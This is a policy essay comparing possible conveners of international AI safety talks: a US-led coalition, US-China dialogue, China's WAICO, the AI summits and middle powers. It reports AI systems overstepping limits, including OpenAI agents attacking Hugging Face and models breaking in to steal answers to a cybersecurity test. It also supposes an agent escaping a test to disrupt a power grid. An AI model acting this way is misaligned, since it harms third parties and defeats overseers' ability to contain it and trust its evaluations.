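In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues against Amodei's June essay. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten coalition members and non-members alike, and that checking compliance requires access to the places where the danger arises, including those in rival countries. Ryan points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. The Soviet Union was a member of the IAEA from the start, which also weakens Altman's use of the agency as a model.

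Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to convene talks on verification, but admits that the record is discouraging. In 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on verifying the ban on biological weapons. Given its attitude to the UN, it might abandon the talks Ryan proposes too.

The coalition could also make a later agreement with China harder. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

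Chip restrictions might not produce the intended restraint. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a mathematical model of a two-country race, developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to Amodei's plan. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe in the country behind ends the sprint, but a smaller supply of chips does not. That would make sharing evidence of AI failures with Beijing more useful than another export ban. Chip controls could still matter in practice if they left China too far behind for a sprint to succeed, which is roughly what Amodei hopes.

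A coalition could still be one institution among several. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies alongside an international inspection agency and a separate agreement on chips. IFP recommends that Washington work on guidelines and verification with China while countries with national AI institutes do similar work together. A coalition could then develop tests that China might adopt later, but it would have to present them as open to revision.

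### The export controls of June 2026

Five days before the lunch in Évian, the United States had shown how abruptly it could cut off its allies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

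Before this order, the US government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The law firm adds that Anthropic had given the government a preview before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the order made no exception for the other G7 countries, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Many close allies were already relying on Mythos for cyber defence, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. These allies lost access without breaking any agreed rule, whereas Altman's forum would have to promise access to countries that comply with its rules.

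About two weeks later the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, though it can still reimpose them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the episode showed the government no longer cared about the strategy behind its AI export programme.

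An example with invented numbers shows why reliable access matters to a convener. Suppose that frontier models are worth 100 a year to a country, and the free models it could download instead are worth 60. Reliable access is worth an extra 40, so the country will accept rules that cost it up to 40. Now suppose it sees a one-in-four chance that Washington will cut it off. If that happened, it would use the free models but lose 40 from the disruption, leaving it with 20. Membership is now worth 80 on average (three quarters of 100 plus one quarter of 20), only 20 more than staying out, so the convener can ask for half as much as before.

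European researchers drew different conclusions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

The allies continued to cooperate with the United States, however. Carney's endorsement came after the order. While the restrictions still applied, the EU and several European governments joined the Pax Silica initiative, which covers AI supply chains and critical minerals. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere described the allies' approach as working with the American system where possible and building "around what we can't". This suggests that the United States can still convene its allies,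 but that they will keep looking for alternatives.

A forum might repair some of the damage by limiting what the United States can do alone. Members could agree on the grounds for a suspension, a notice period and a right to have the suspension reviewed. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something similar, saying that partners should help design controls. The commitment problem would remain, though, because a future president could ignore the limits.

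### Washington's willingness to lead

The Trump administration has convened allies on supply chains through Pax Silica, but it has shown much less interest in common safety rules. Altman and Hassabis supported Amodei's call for pacing in September, but Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), but the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which a coalition could build on. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety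 through state and federal action* (2026) had already presented American rules as the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

Some American conservatives oppose the idea because they fear foreign influence over AI rules. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that a multinational regime could import foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say. A coalition led by Washington would protect the United States against this better than a UN treaty would, but American allies would still expect some influence over the rules.

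Congress could push the administration towards safety rules, though probably not very far. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Wiblin thinks most members of both parties probably support tighter chip controls on China, and he expects these controls would strengthen Washington's position if it ever wanted a treaty with Beijing. The part of Amodei's coalition that withholds technology from rivals may therefore become law well before the part that sets common safety standards.

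## The case for starting with the United States and China

The UN process lacks American support, and a coalition led by Washington could not bind Chinese developers. Another approach is to start with the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of the most capable models. Other countries could join their agreement later, but no agreement could do much about frontier models if either of the two refused it. The experts at the private meeting in July 2026 took much the same view.

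The two governments also don't need an outside convener. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have hosted each other in 2026, and either can put AI on the agenda. But they have no secretariat to keep a single record of what they agreed. Each government publishes its own account of a summit, and some of their understandings on AI exist only in remarks to reporters.

### Beijing and Washington

In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing, but accounts of the result differ. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries agreed after the summit to set one up. The Straits Times reports in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that they did not formalise the idea at the time. Both may be right, since governments can agree in principle without writing anything down. Officials did not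 hold a first meeting until four months later.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles China's economic policy, discussed AI and tariffs in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, although the governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

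The summit in Washington put both ideas in writing. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. It also said the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry listed both in its own eight-point account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. These are the firmest commitments of the year because both governments have put them on record.

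The fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An agent that escapes during a test, a stolen model, or an attack by criminals using a model that anyone can download might qualify. It also isn't obvious whom to call. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that most governments have no department for AI (ABP Live, *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

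Trump also set limits on the cooperation. After the summit he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which could matter for AI too because an AI incident may look like a military attack before anyone knows its cause.

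### Shenzhen and the G20

Bessent described a fuller plan on 10 November, before the next summit. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

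The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little in writing. According to the Chinese account described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the presidents promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

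The most specific result comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz.

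Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A rule for all major military actions would go much further, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how such a rule would work or be monitored. A commander who approves 500 targets with one click and a commander who examines every strike could both claim to comply.

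Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. Less than two months earlier he had wanted to leave AI policy unchanged, so the announcement is weak evidence of a settled American position.

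The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Интерфакс's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), a Russian wire report from 5 December. This would be the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year.

The trade dispute around these meetings is unresolved. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the current truce ends on 10 January 2027 and that Washington announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on China. The Commerce Department has also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations, so it benefits from meetings that senior officials hold anyway, but it could also end if relations break down over tariffs or chips.

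### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the United States and China probably can't reach strong binding agreements for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel." Each government would reduce the risks at home because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would share what they learn. Each country would make the most important decisions domestically, and any binding agreement would be an added benefit.

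Starting with the United States and China is partly meant to make both countries better at safety. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, and they could explain how to test whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operator. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system that requires developers to register and test their models. Sheehan thinks that they did this without dramatically slowing innovation, and that American officials could learn from the system without copying its censorship.

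Such exchanges are risky because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would accept sharing a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If the trade-off is worse, officials could discuss only general approaches to testing.

The talks would also show each government what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders tend to assume that their rival is neglecting safety in order to win. A Chinese official's assurance that his government takes a risk seriously proves little, but Sheehan argues that a long discussion often shows whether the other side has really thought about the risk and worked on safeguards. This only works if someone at the talks can tell a serious testing programme from a rehearsed answer.

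Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing models for dangerous biological abilities costs a country 5 and reduces its expected losses by 20. The country gains 15 whether or not its rival also tests, so it only needs to know how to test and doesn't need an agreement.

A pause in development is harder. Suppose each country gains 10 if both pause and nothing if neither does. If only one pauses, it loses 10 and its rival gains 15. Each country then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if they share information. But suppose both learn that their own next model is more dangerous than they thought, so that continuing alone is worth only 5. Each would then rather pause if it expected the other to pause too.

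So exchanging evidence about AI failures could make a pause possible, though each side would still need a way to check that the other had stopped. The model of a two-country race described earlier supports the idea that such an exchange could help, because in it the country that was behind stopped sprinting when it feared a catastrophe more.

Sheehan's one condition is that the dialogue must not become a trade of more safety from China for more chips, because a half-hearted concession will not solve a technical problem that keeps changing. He would walk away if that trade is all Chinese officials want. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Greer said the September talks did not cover sales of advanced chips, but safety and chips will be hard to keep apart while Bessent and He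 deal with both.

### Earlier hotlines and the 2015 cyber agreement

An alert system works only if someone answers, and the record is discouraging. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart through the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had created for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has researched AI talks at the think tank GovAI, warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

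Unrelated disputes have also halted talks. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change. Even if the two governments agreed about AI, a crisis over Taiwan could halt their talks on it when they might need them most.

Even a working hotline can only pass on what the caller says. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and disrupts a Chinese electricity grid. The American government would want to tell the Chinese government that it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered an attack. To be believed, it would have to hand over evidence, such as logs showing what the developer had told the agent to do. Those logs could reveal company secrets or weaknesses in American defences. The two governments would therefore need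 to agree in advance what evidence to share, and to involve the companies that hold it.

A dispute over intent also undermined the cyber agreement Xi made on a 2015 state visit. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A similar dispute is under way over AI. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a rival's model, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

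The military understanding reported from Shenzhen could fail for the same reason, since outsiders cannot easily see how much a human contributed to a decision. A promise to report accidents is more likely to work. A government whose AI has caused damage abroad has its own reason to tell the other side, because a credible warning may prevent retaliation. It has much less reason to report a failure that nobody else has noticed.

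Kimmel asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for the dialogue. One group was made up of seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and the other of six people who had taken part in unofficial talks or worked on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people found through personal contacts and referrals cannot represent either profession, but the greater pessimism of those who had negotiated with China is still a warning.

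When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats ranked near the top, along with misuse by non-state actors. On these subjects, both governments mostly fear the same third parties, and neither has to slow its own developers much to cooperate. Kimmel therefore recommends a working group that starts by sharing information on one or two such subjects.

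Some American sceptics object that long negotiations benefit China by delaying changes it does not want. Kimmel accepts that either government might want to be seen talking while doing nothing, but does not think this rules out cooperation on shared dangers. A simple test of the talks would be whether, by the time the trade truce runs out, the incident channel has named contacts and has carried a practice alert.

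### Countries outside the talks

A deal between the United States and China could become a rule for everyone else. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. The warning also applies to the US-China dialogue, though Pakistan did not direct it there. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop their companies from publishing powerful open-weight models, a hospital in Karachi that relied on free Chinese models could lose access to the next version without its government having had any say.

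The excluded countries may also know things that the two powers overlook. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off the OpenAI agents that attacked the company in July. The team used an open Chinese model instead. A ban on such models might make some attacks harder, but it could also have left Hugging Face without its best defence. Delangue thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries control AI.

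A narrower gap is that the incident channel would connect only Washington and Beijing. An American or Chinese system could just as easily damage a bank in Brazil, and nothing announced so far would require anyone to warn Brazil.

Supporters of a bilateral start can reply that more agreements can follow the first. The climate summits offer some support, since the more open one in Cancún adopted much of what a few leaders had agreed in Copenhagen. A US-China text on incidents could develop similarly if the two governments published their definitions, invited comments and let other countries receive alerts. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed a similar progression to the Security Council. Governments would first make narrow promises that every country could accept, then build ways to check one another's promises, and then create a global alert system.

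The comparison is weak in one respect, however, because the UN climate process already existed and could take over the Copenhagen deal. The Global Dialogue could perhaps do the same for AI, and China would probably welcome that, but the United States would not. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Part of the appeal of bilateral talks is that Washington accepts them, but it does so partly because they involve only two countries.

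The G20 summit in Miami will bring both presidents together with many of the governments they have left out. The two countries could use it to present a joint text on incidents to a wider group for the first time. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

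## The case for other hosts: China's new organisation, the summits and middle powers

Governments left out of talks between the United States and China can turn to other hosts. In 2026 China founded an organisation that any state may join. The AI summits have moved to a new country each time since 2023, but never to the United States or China. Some middle powers (countries with diplomatic or technical influence but less power than either of those two) could also bring rivals together or agree on rules among themselves.

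### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would accept any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. No country announced its membership for a year, according to *China Plants The Flag* in the newsletter aicentral. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

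China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, so it is neither a UN agency nor, formally, an arm of the Chinese state. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November China counted 38 founding members.

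China was the first country to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO, a step usually needed before a treaty binds a signatory. It did so in November, when its foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The ministry's spokesman said the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, whereas in 2025 Ma had put guidelines first. For now, WAICO looks more like a development agency than a place to negotiate limits on frontier models.

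### What members gain

Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to calls from the "Global South", a loose term for developing countries. He also promised these countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places were split evenly among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year, which could staff a small testing office but would not build a national industry.

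At the private meeting of experts in July 2026 that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants thought China had helped other countries build AI capacity more through its open models than through diplomatic commitments. Anyone can download those models for free, so a country doesn't need to join WAICO to benefit from them.

WAICO's entry rule is another attraction. WAICO expects its members only to be sovereign states, whereas the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada initiated in 2018, expects its members to share democratic values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance bodies and texts and concluded that no existing organisation both had open membership with no test of values and built its agenda around development.

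To compare priorities, they scored each text 0, 0.5 or 1 on how strongly it emphasised each of several principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue together scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2.

The formula slightly favours positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts only two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. WAICO's position is also less unusual than it first appears, since UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all states and strongly emphasises development, scored +1, not far below the +1.5 of China's own 2023 initiative. The study also relied on WAICO's founding statements, which are easier to keep broad than a negotiated law. Still, the comparison helps explain why a government that dislikes outside criticism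 of its political system, or needs computers and engineers, might prefer WAICO to a Western group.

Many governments seem to agree. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* lists five members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN among the founders in July. It attributes the split in the bloc to different development needs and technology partnerships. Vietnam and Brunei signed later that month, bringing the total to at least seven of ASEAN's eleven members.

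Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, including South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya. Some of the experts in July were therefore wrong to say it had few African signatories when they dismissed it as mainly an exercise in optics. They also said it had few high-level signatories and lacked clear commitments, and the complaint about commitments is harder to answer.

### Could China's rivals trust it?

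WAICO can train engineers in Laos without American trust, but it would need the trust of at least some of China's rivals to convene talks on frontier models. No major Western democracy has joined the organisation.

China proposed WAICO, will host it and is offering much of the training. When Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, its funding and decision-making rules were still undefined. Both matter a great deal to a rival because, if China paid most of the budget and chose the head of the secretariat, other members might hesitate to criticise a Chinese company even if each had an equal vote.

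Suppose criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack banks in Tanzania. A neutral body would ask the developer what safeguards it had tested and publish the answer, even an unwelcome one. WAICO's staff would have to do this from Shanghai, watched by a government that wants Chinese models to spread. If they did it well, the organisation's reputation would improve quickly. The United States would face the same suspicion of bias if it ran a forum that had to investigate OpenAI.

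Confidential information is a bigger obstacle. Talks on frontier AI safety may require governments to share test methods or details of unpatched weaknesses. Washington would be very unlikely to send these to a secretariat in Shanghai, especially one that also serves Russia and Iran.

Sources also differ on how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls it a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. But Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-backed World Internet Conference, presents the WAICO proposal as a Chinese contribution while arguing for a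 system centred on the UN. WAICO could support the UN by training officials who then take part in the UN's Dialogue, but it would compete with the UN if it wrote its own standards and asked members to adopt them.

India stayed out, although many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules by staying away. A sceptical government that joins any new organisation early may be able to shape its rules on voting and money, but it also makes the organisation look more widely accepted before knowing what those rules will be.

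### The summits and their hosts

The AI summits have no founding treaty and no fixed membership. Each host chooses the theme, invites the guests and leads the drafting of any declaration, and then another country takes over. This makes the summits quick to organise and easy to redirect.

The summits' names show the change of direction. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), Bletchley concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added AI's opportunities to the agenda in 2024, and France added separate tracks for Paris on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture.

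Summit guest lists also change. Tanner and colleagues trace the presence of company executives at the 2026 G7 lunch in Évian to the Paris summit, where France had already placed business leaders alongside heads of state. But a longer guest list doesn't ensure agreement. In New Delhi, Kratsios and Altman expressed opposite views of global governance.

The summits have still achieved more than many better organised forums. Velasco and colleagues credit them with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, an international scientific report, and the creation of government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Leading companies from North America, Europe, China and the Middle East also made voluntary safety commitments. Neither WAICO nor the US-led Pax Silica initiative has got American and Chinese developers to sign up to the same commitments.

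The summits' regular dates helped by creating deadlines. In Seoul, governments got companies to promise to present their risk management plans at the next summit, in Paris. But such a deadline works only if the next host wants to enforce it, and a government that wants to attract investment has little reason to embarrass companies over promises they made to the previous host.

Expertise can also be lost when the summits change hosts. The first hosts knew a good deal about advanced AI safety, and Velasco and colleagues worried that later hosts might know less. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and its officials will have to learn much of what the Indian organisers already know.

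### Separate tracks for separate guests

Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks for the summits, to keep them focused on advanced AI without shutting out everyone else. These tracks are unrelated to track 1 and track 2 diplomacy. The group included British, American and Chinese researchers and Google DeepMind employees, and it consulted organisers of earlier summits.

| | Advanced AI track | Public interest track |
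|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety, cross-border risks and compatible rules | How AI can benefit society, and its wider effects |
| Countries | A core group that meets set criteria | A broader group |
| Who chooses them | The criteria, which the organisers review periodically | The host, a steering committee from the core group, or both |
| Who sets the agenda | The core countries | The host |

Leading AI companies would take part in the advanced AI track, perhaps only as observers. The core countries would choose each host two years in advance from among themselves, rotating between regions when feasible. The previous, current and next hosts would work together, and a small permanent staff would preserve what they learned. For the Geneva summit, for example, Swiss officials would plan with officials from India, the previous host, and from the next host.

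This would make it harder for one host to drop a subject, but a host could still do so because it would keep the final say over what its own summit produces. The proposal also suits the subject, because a discussion of how to contain a model that evades its operators would probably make more progress among twenty governments that understand the problem than among 190 reading prepared statements.

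Its weakness is the choice of core countries. Suggested criteria include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts, and whether it has AI regulation or is developing it. Requiring strong capabilities would exclude almost all of Africa, but Nigeria and Kenya might qualify if developing regulation is enough, since both have had AI bills before their parliaments. The group's character depends on how the organisers combine the criteria, and existing members would presumably have the most influence over that.

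A country outside the core group also could not do any of three things: set the advanced AI agenda, vote on the next host or host a summit itself. Even with regional rotation, the summit could not go to Africa until an African country qualified for the core group.

### Middle powers and neutral hosts

Every summit so far has taken place in a country that could loosely be called a middle power. Such countries can often talk to both Washington and Beijing, which each have less reason to fear that a middle power will use a meeting to win the AI race than that their rival will.

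*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the case for Britain, citing its strong AI safety research, its place in Pax Silica, its dialogue with both the United States and China, and its ties with richer and poorer countries through the Commonwealth. Britain's safety institute would also allow it to offer practical help as well as a venue. However, membership of Pax Silica makes Britain seem a less neutral host to China.

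Switzerland can host discreet talks. The American and Chinese governments held official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and the Swiss government helps convene the annual AI for Good summit there. A quiet meeting may suit two rivals better than a summit, where journalists are present and leaders want something to announce. Switzerland has less to offer if the two sides need a third party to test a model.

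Singapore has some of both advantages. It has published guidance on governing generative AI and proposed a digital trade agreement for ASEAN, whose members include countries inside and outside WAICO. It did not join WAICO in July. It could therefore work with neighbours that have made different choices, on a subject they already discuss.

It is harder to argue for Canada as a host. Its researchers and diplomats are well connected, but Carney has already accepted the idea of a coalition led by the United States. Middle-power initiatives can also become narrower, as the Global Partnership on AI did. It appealed to shared democratic values, which left no obvious place for China, and the OECD now hosts it.

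All four lack leverage over the two leading countries. If they jointly required a safety test before a model's release, they could keep untested products out of their own markets but could not control their release or use in the United States and China. The Netherlands and Japan could apply more pressure by withholding chipmaking equipment, but they would lose their neutrality if they did so against one side. Middle powers have convened a treaty on landmines without the great powers, but a treaty on frontier models would leave most of the danger in place if it did not bind the countries building them.

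Chatham House therefore gives middle powers the more modest task of making different countries' AI rules work together. In Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Countries would agree on terms and risk categories, use comparable documents and incident reports, and test models in several languages.

In an invented example, five countries each require their own safety test, and each test costs a small company 10, so selling in all five costs 50. If the countries instead accept one common test and each charges 1 to check the paperwork, the total falls to 15. A start-up in Nairobi would gain more from this than Google would. A shared test could also give the US and China a method already tried elsewhere to adopt later, though nothing would oblige them to.

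Even access to both sides is becoming harder to keep. Reuters obtained a draft US State Department letter warning partner countries that they could lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined a rival initiative, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. The draft, which did not name China, said that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It is not known whether Washington has sent the letter.

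The warning would matter most to Kazakhstan, the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It is an unlikely neutral host for talks on frontier safety, since it has no great reputation for testing models, but its double membership gives it the access a go-between needs. If Washington punishes Kazakhstan, Singapore and others will probably be more careful about working with China, even where that work could help the United States.

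### Who gets a share in the agenda

At the WAICO launch, Guterres said that every nation needed "a seat at the table". African, Asian and Latin American governments also want a say in what is discussed, since attending is worth less if others have already set the agenda.

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western countries and companies dominate AI rules and often overlook the priorities of countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They cite the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and the Global Partnership on AI as frameworks gaining influence without most of these countries. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so their governments understandably put access before the control of superintelligence.

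The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows how the agenda might change. It covers four groups of risks:

- environmental damage, including electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies
- problems with the systems themselves, such as bias and poor data protection
- wider effects on jobs, gender equality and access to AI
- threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of local knowledge

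A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would reveal none of these problems. A frontier developer could pass every safety test discussed at Bletchley and still build a data centre that takes water from a dry town. To the town's residents, leaving that problem off the agenda is a political choice.

None of the forums outside the UN gives these governments an equal share yet. France invited a few of them to the G7 summit in Évian, but the G7 members wrote the declarations. WAICO offers formal membership to everyone, though China wrote the plan that accompanied the proposal. The two-track summit would let excluded countries discuss the public benefits of AI while the core group handled the most powerful systems.

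Velasco and colleagues warned that a broader summit could get caught up in disputes such as the regulation of social media and lose its focus on advanced AI. Few other forums concentrate on the most capable systems, so this would be a serious loss.

Giving regional organisations a few seats would not require a broad summit. The African Union, which represents 55 countries, and ASEAN could each take one seat on the committee that plans the advanced AI track. They could ask, for instance, that alerts about a dangerous model also go to countries that use it but don't develop it, which is a frontier safety issue by any definition. No charter binds the host, so Switzerland could offer these seats for Geneva in 2027 without anyone's permission, but the next host could remove them just as easily.

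## The case for a formal role for people who build AI systems

Whoever convenes the talks will have to write rules for systems that few people outside the companies that build them have examined. Some company employees already sit on the UN's Scientific Panel in a personal capacity, and the proposed summit track on advanced AI would admit companies, perhaps only as observers. A formal role would go further. People who build these systems could serve as official advisers, answer governments' questions in writing and help try out inspections, but only governments would vote.

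The case for this rests on failure-mode knowledge, the first-hand experience of failures that companies often keep to themselves.

### What insiders know

Frontier developers use models they have not released and may never release. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had never planned to release the prototype. A treaty that required a licence only before release would not have covered this model, and a negotiator who had seen only finished products might not think to include such models.

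Insiders also know about near misses. If an engineer happens to see an agent trying to leave its test environment and stops it, the company learns which barrier failed, but there is no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to find.

People who build AI systems also know where tests mislead. In one case, models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. If nobody had noticed, an official who saw only the score would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Tests also have a more basic weakness than cheating. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

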